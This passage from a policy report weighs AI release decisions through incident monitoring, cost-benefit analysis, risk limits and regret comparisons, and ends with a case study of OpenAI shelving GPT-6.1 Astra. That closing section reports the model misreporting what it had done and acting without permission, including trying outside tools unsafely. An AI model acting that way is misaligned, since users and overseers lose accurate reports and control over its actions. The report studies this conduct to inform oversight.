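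The cost should be modest for hosts, which usually count requests for billing. It is greater for a small app maker that has never sorted its users by purpose. The EU's law reduces duplication by letting makers of some regulated products add AI monitoring to the systems they already have. Agencies also need staff, so it makes more sense to start with totals from the few largest hosts than to demand full data from every company.

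The hardest objection is that companies will report less if regulators use the reports against them. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that publishing figures on misuse could encourage companies to detect less of it. Suppose the true rate is 4 incidents per million sessions, so 10 million sessions produce 40. A company that reports 30% of them sends in 12 reports, and the formula gives 4.0. If the company stops looking and sends in only one report, an analyst who still assumes 30% gets 0.9, and the product seems four times safer than before.

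Legal protection for prompt reports might help, but a monitoring body also needs a source that the company doesn't control, such as hospital records, complaints or the body's own sample of sessions. It could then notice if the company began reporting a smaller share of known incidents. Regulators can penalize companies only for missing logs and late reports, so that a company isn't punished for finding more incidents. A company that can't show how it looks for incidents should get no credit for reporting few.

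### What nobody can do yet

Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on when one AI incident ends and another begins, or on whether a fault that recurs counts once or many times. They also leave open how to count harm that one model causes across many people or products. Both illustrations depend on these counting rules. A government could choose its own rules now, but its figures would be comparable with other countries' only if they chose the same ones. Until countries agree, it could publish two counts, one of separate faults and one of people affected.

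Near misses would give analysts more events to work with, but AI has no widely used system for collecting them. Warning signs are scattered among developers, cloud companies and app makers, and Sidhu and colleagues list how these should share responsibility for monitoring as an open problem. Even within one company, automated detection misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A company could use the overlap between its automated alerts and its users' complaints to estimate how many incidents both had missed, but the most obvious failures would tend to appear in both, so the estimate would probably be too low.

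Trends over several years are even harder to estimate. The AI Incident Database uses several classification schemes, and according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Schemes also go out of date. One based on the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other", but revising it breaks the comparison with earlier years. Forecasting is well established in aviation and epidemiology but has barely begun for AI incidents. It is hardest for kinds of failure that have never happened, because there are no reports with which to update the rate estimated from the tests.

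## How harm is weighed against benefit

Linked records can give a policymaker a harm rate with an uncertainty range. To decide whether to allow a release, the policymaker also needs an estimate of the benefit and a rule for comparing the two. Economists usually recommend the option with the highest expected net benefit. Safety regulators in aviation and nuclear power set a limit on risk. Some researchers think the chance of an AI disaster is too uncertain for either approach, so they look for an option with tolerable results whatever that chance is.

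A hypothetical release shows where these rules lead to different decisions. Releasing a new model to the public would bring $20 billion in benefits and $3 billion in ordinary harm, such as fraud, each year. It would also create a small yearly chance of a disaster costing $2,000 billion, and expert estimates of that chance range from 0.1% to 2%. If the developer gives access only to vetted users, 60% of the benefit remains, but only 10% of the ordinary harm and 10% of the chance of disaster.

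| Billions of dollars a year | Public release | Vetted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Ordinary harm | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Yearly chance of disaster | 0.1% to 2% | 0.01% to 0.2% | 0 |
| **Net benefit at the lowest chance** | **+15** | **+11.5** | **0** |
| **Net benefit at the highest chance** | **−23** | **+7.7** | **0** |

### The highest expected net benefit

If p is the yearly chance of disaster under public release, the net benefits are:

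public release: 20 − 3 − 2,000p = 17 − 2,000p

vetted access: 12 − 0.3 − 200p = 11.7 − 200p

The two are equal when p is about 0.29%. Below that, public release is better, and above it, vetted access is.

To include deaths in such a sum, economists use what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used a value of more than $13 million per life in 2024. At that value, the $2,000 billion disaster is equivalent to roughly 150,000 deaths.

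Defenders of cost-benefit analysis point out that holding a model back also harms people, such as patients who would have got a correct diagnosis sooner. The method measures this harm on the same scale as harm from a release. It also requires the analyst to write down every assumption, so a critic can change one and see whether the result changes.

The result depends most on the assumed chance of disaster. If 0.1% and 2% are equally likely to be right, public release has an expected net loss of $4 billion, while vetted access has an expected net benefit of $9.6 billion. An official would need to be about 90% sure of the lower figure for public release to be the better choice. Nobody has a record of such disasters that could justify that confidence.

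### A limit on risk

Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between limits like these, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain. Engineers call this standard ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

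In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give several reasons for trying limits on AI risk. A company that has already trained an expensive model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. The same limit can apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that companies don't spend heavily on preventing one and neglect the other. Companies can also choose the cheapest way to meet the limit.

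If a regulator sets the limit at a 0.5% yearly chance of the disaster, vetted access passes even on the most pessimistic estimate. Whether public release passes depends on how the regulator summarizes the experts' range. The ordinary midpoint is 1.05%, which is over the limit, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, a common way to average small chances, is only 0.45%. The regulator would have to choose a method in advance to keep developers from choosing the one that suits them.

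The limit also doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. At a chance of 0.4%, it allows public release, although vetted access would be worth $1.9 billion more. If the model's benefit were $200 billion instead of $20 billion, public release would be the better choice even at 2%, but the limit would forbid it. Adding the ALARP standard fixes the problem at 0.4%. The regulator would require vetting there, because it costs $8 billion in lost benefit and prevents $9.9 billion in expected harm. At 0.1%, vetting costs the same but prevents only $4.5 billion. ALARP might still require it where cost-benefit analysis would not, because the cost may not be grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

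Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits on risk from other industries or countries. Many therefore agree on a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual, but they disagree widely about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable chance ranges from 1 in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The invented limit of 0.5% is 5,000 times as high as the British figure, for a disaster far worse than 1,000 deaths. A worldwide AI release serves many more people than a tunnel does, which justifies some of the difference. Still, a government that copied existing limits would have to forbid even vetted access, unless it had good evidence that the chance of disaster was much lower than the experts' lowest estimate.

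Risk limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest either asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the total, or having the regulator check the result. They want risk limits to inform decisions but not settle them, because the estimates are so unreliable. A company could use a limit to work out which abilities in a model would be too dangerous without more safeguards, and then test for those abilities. Crossing the limit might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

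Companies have mostly set limits on AI systems' abilities without first setting limits on risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but did not specify whether these would be levels of risk or levels of ability. The proposed threshold for cyberattacks, a single completed attack on a practice network, is a level of ability.

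### Choosing when nobody knows the chance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases similar enough to provide a base rate and no tested theory from which to calculate a probability. That leaves forecasters' judgement, and nobody can check how good forecasters are at predicting something that happens at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor were objecting to estimates of human extinction, but much of their argument applies to the 0.1% and 2% figures here.

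In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) describe a recent guide for policymakers, written with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila. The guide recommends making society more resilient instead of relying only on predictions. Governments would reduce weak points, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to change course as they learn more. Régis and colleagues warn that waiting for conclusive data could mean acting too late.

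One way to choose without probabilities is to compare regrets. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been.

| Billions of dollars a year | Regret if the chance is 0.1% | Regret if the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 0 | 30.7 |
| Vetted access | 3.5 | 0 |
| No release | 15 | 7.7 |

Vetted access can turn out at most $3.5 billion worse than the best choice, far less than either alternative could, so someone who wants to avoid a large mistake would choose it. Its worst possible outcome is also better than theirs. This is a good argument for vetting in the example, and it doesn't require anyone to say which chance is more likely.

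However, the rule does require a range, and the answer depends entirely on the ends of that range. If one expert thinks a 15% chance is possible, vetted access could lose $18.3 billion, more than the $15 billion that refusing to release might forgo. The rule then favours no release. Somebody still has to judge whether a probability of 15% is a serious possibility.

Resilience has a similar limitation, because a finance ministry still needs a rough probability of disaster to decide how much to spend on it. If $1 billion a year spent on backup systems and emergency planning would halve the cost of the disaster, the programme would at least pay for itself anywhere in the experts' range with public release, but with vetted access it would do so only if the chance of disaster under public release would have been 1% or more. The main advantage of resilience is that the same backups also help when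 the disaster comes from another company's model, from downloaded weights or from an ordinary power failure. RAND also makes an economic case for resilience in a paper on competition between countries, arguing that a country keeps only the benefits of AI that remain after accidents, misuse and disruption.

### What better information is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. The example allows a price for it. At even odds, an official who has to decide without knowing the chance chooses vetted access, with an expected net benefit of $9.6 billion. An official who could learn the truth first would choose public release if the chance was 0.1% and vetted access if it was 2%:

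(15 + 7.7) ÷ 2 − 9.6 = $1.75 billion a year

That is more than 20 times the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. All of the gain comes from allowing a wider release if the model turns out to be fairly safe, because the official was going to be cautious anyway. Monitoring bodies usually justify their budgets differently, by the disasters they might prevent.

Information that couldn't change the decision is worth nothing by this calculation. If the experts' range were 0.5% to 2%, vetted access would be better at both ends, so a study showing which end was right wouldn't change the release decision. It might still help with other decisions, such as how much to spend on backups.

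Real studies are also sometimes wrong. The next table shows the value of a study that gets the chance right a given share of the time, again starting from even odds.

| How often the study is right | Value per year |
|---|---|
| 80% | nothing |
| 90% | $0.04 billion |
| 95% | $0.9 billion |
| 100% | $1.75 billion |

The official needs to be about 90% sure before switching to public release, so a reassuring result from a study that is right 80% of the time wouldn't change the decision. Several such results together could be enough, provided the studies don't share the same errors. A monitoring body can do this kind of calculation before it commissions any research, to find out how convincing the evidence would need to be.

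Waiting to see whether a disaster happens provides evidence too slowly to be useful. An official who initially considered a 0.1% and a 2% chance of disaster equally likely would need about 113 years of public release without a disaster to become sufficiently confident that the lower figure was correct. Faster evidence has to come from evaluations, usage data and near misses.

Delaying release for a study also has a cost. If the developer releases nothing while the study runs, and the decision covers one year, that cost reaches the $1.75 billion in less than two months. Giving vetted users access at once and studying the model in the meantime costs less. The developer can then widen access if the results are good.

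### Who loses, and what cannot be undone

Net benefit is a total, so it can hide a transfer from one group to another. Suppose the $20 billion benefit is $200 for each of 100 million customers, and the $3 billion harm is $30,000 for each of 100,000 fraud victims. The net benefit is $17 billion, so the customers could in principle compensate the victims and still be better off, but nothing in a release requires them to. Values based on what people would pay also give more weight to the rich, who can pay more.

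Safety regulators set one limit for the risk to any single person and another for accidents that kill many. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for the risk to schools, hospitals and prisons. A rule for chatbots could likewise set stricter limits for the risk to teenagers, if a monitoring body reported harm rates by age instead of one average for all users.

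A 2% yearly chance of disaster adds up to about 18% over ten years, and a society may never recover from a large enough disaster. In that case, the $2,000 billion figure understates the loss. If the true cost were ten times as high, the break-even chance would fall from 0.29% to about 0.03%, and vetted access would be better across the experts' whole range. Some people would refuse to put any price on the end of civilisation, and for that kind of event a limit on the risk is easier to defend than a calculation of costs and benefits.

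The decision may also be irreversible. A developer can open a vetted model to the public next year, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The yearly figures leave out the value of being able to change course, which favours starting with restricted access even when the expected net benefits are close.

### When a rival has already released

Company policies often depend on what competitors do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and other parts of the new policy.

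The clause has a sound basis, since a release adds less harm when criminals can already use an equally capable model. But it also adds less benefit, because customers can use the rival's model too. Suppose the hypothetical release has a 2% chance of disaster, and the rival's model already accounts for 90% of both the harm and the benefit. The release then adds $2 billion in benefit and $4.3 billion in expected harm, so its expected harm still exceeds its benefit. A developer that reduced only the harm figure, and left the benefit at $20 billion, would calculate a net gain of $15.7 billion.

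A worse problem arises when companies count releases that haven't happened yet. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Risk could then build up even if each release added little. OpenAI's clause guards against some of this by requiring the company to wait for an actual release and say publicly that it is responding to one, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

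### How people measure the benefits

The $20 billion in the example is as hard to estimate as the chance of disaster. Revenue is the easiest measure of benefit to get, and maritime regulators have used it. They estimated how much revenue aviation companies earn for each death society tolerates, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue misses much of the value of scientific discoveries. It also misses what people gain from free products.

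Economists can measure the value of free products by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give one up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in the United States and reported in 2025 that users wanted $98 on average to go without it for a month. Across 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

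Another approach is to estimate benefit from the hours AI saves. In a 2025 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. In a METR trial that year, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI systems have improved a great deal since, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

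Many official figures only count users. Régis and colleagues cite OECD data showing that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023, and that a third of individuals had used generative AI. These numbers help to estimate exposure, but a firm that uses AI may gain a great deal or nothing. Developers tend to describe benefits in words. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits AI with faster scientific discovery, new businesses, help finding treatments and stronger national security, and gives these as reasons to keep building it.

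None of these methods measures the benefit of a single release. People might demand $98 a month to give up all generative AI, but very little to switch from one company's model to another's. The $97 billion also isn't directly comparable to the estimate that a public release of a Mythos-level model adds $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime. The $97 billion covers every generative AI product but only American consumers, while the cybercrime estimate covers a single model and the whole world.

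The best measurements come from narrow uses where benefit and harm have the same unit. Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is clearly an improvement even without putting a price on a crash. For general-purpose models, experts often have to weigh benefit against harm by judgement, as the American government did in its 2024 review of open weights. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thought the benefits of the most advanced open-weight models probably outweighed their marginal risks for the time being, but that this could change with the next generation.

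### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

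OpenAI publicly explained the decision by comparing the model's behaviour with the previous model's. It does not appear to have published an estimate of the harm a release would have caused, or of what customers would lose without it. It also has not made clear exactly what standard the model had to meet. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, concern what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous ability needs sufficient safeguards before release. Jain's reasons were about what GPT-6.1 Astra tended to do, which a limit on abilities can miss.

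Still, the decision is easy to defend. Customers had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two models, and only until a better-behaved successor arrived. If OpenAI was too cautious, the mistake was small and correctable. The other model might have acted without permission for a very large number of users.

Vetted access, the safest choice in the invented example, would have helped less here. Vetting keeps out people who want to do harm, but a model that oversteps its instructions does so for honest customers too. If a vetting scheme kept 60% of the users and nothing else changed, it would keep about 60% of both the harm and the benefit. A release that did more harm than good would still do so, on a smaller scale. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's own staff, who may use a model long before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists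 alignment tests and close monitoring as safeguards for internal use.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the outcome but objects that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such a decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. All of these people belong to a company that earns money from releases. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up, and proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

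An outside decision-maker would need more information than the public explanation contains, including how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions or exceeded its permission, how many tasks users were likely to give it, and how much damage a typical failure would do. OpenAI already has a way to estimate the first of these. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It could publish the same comparison for a model it decides not to release.
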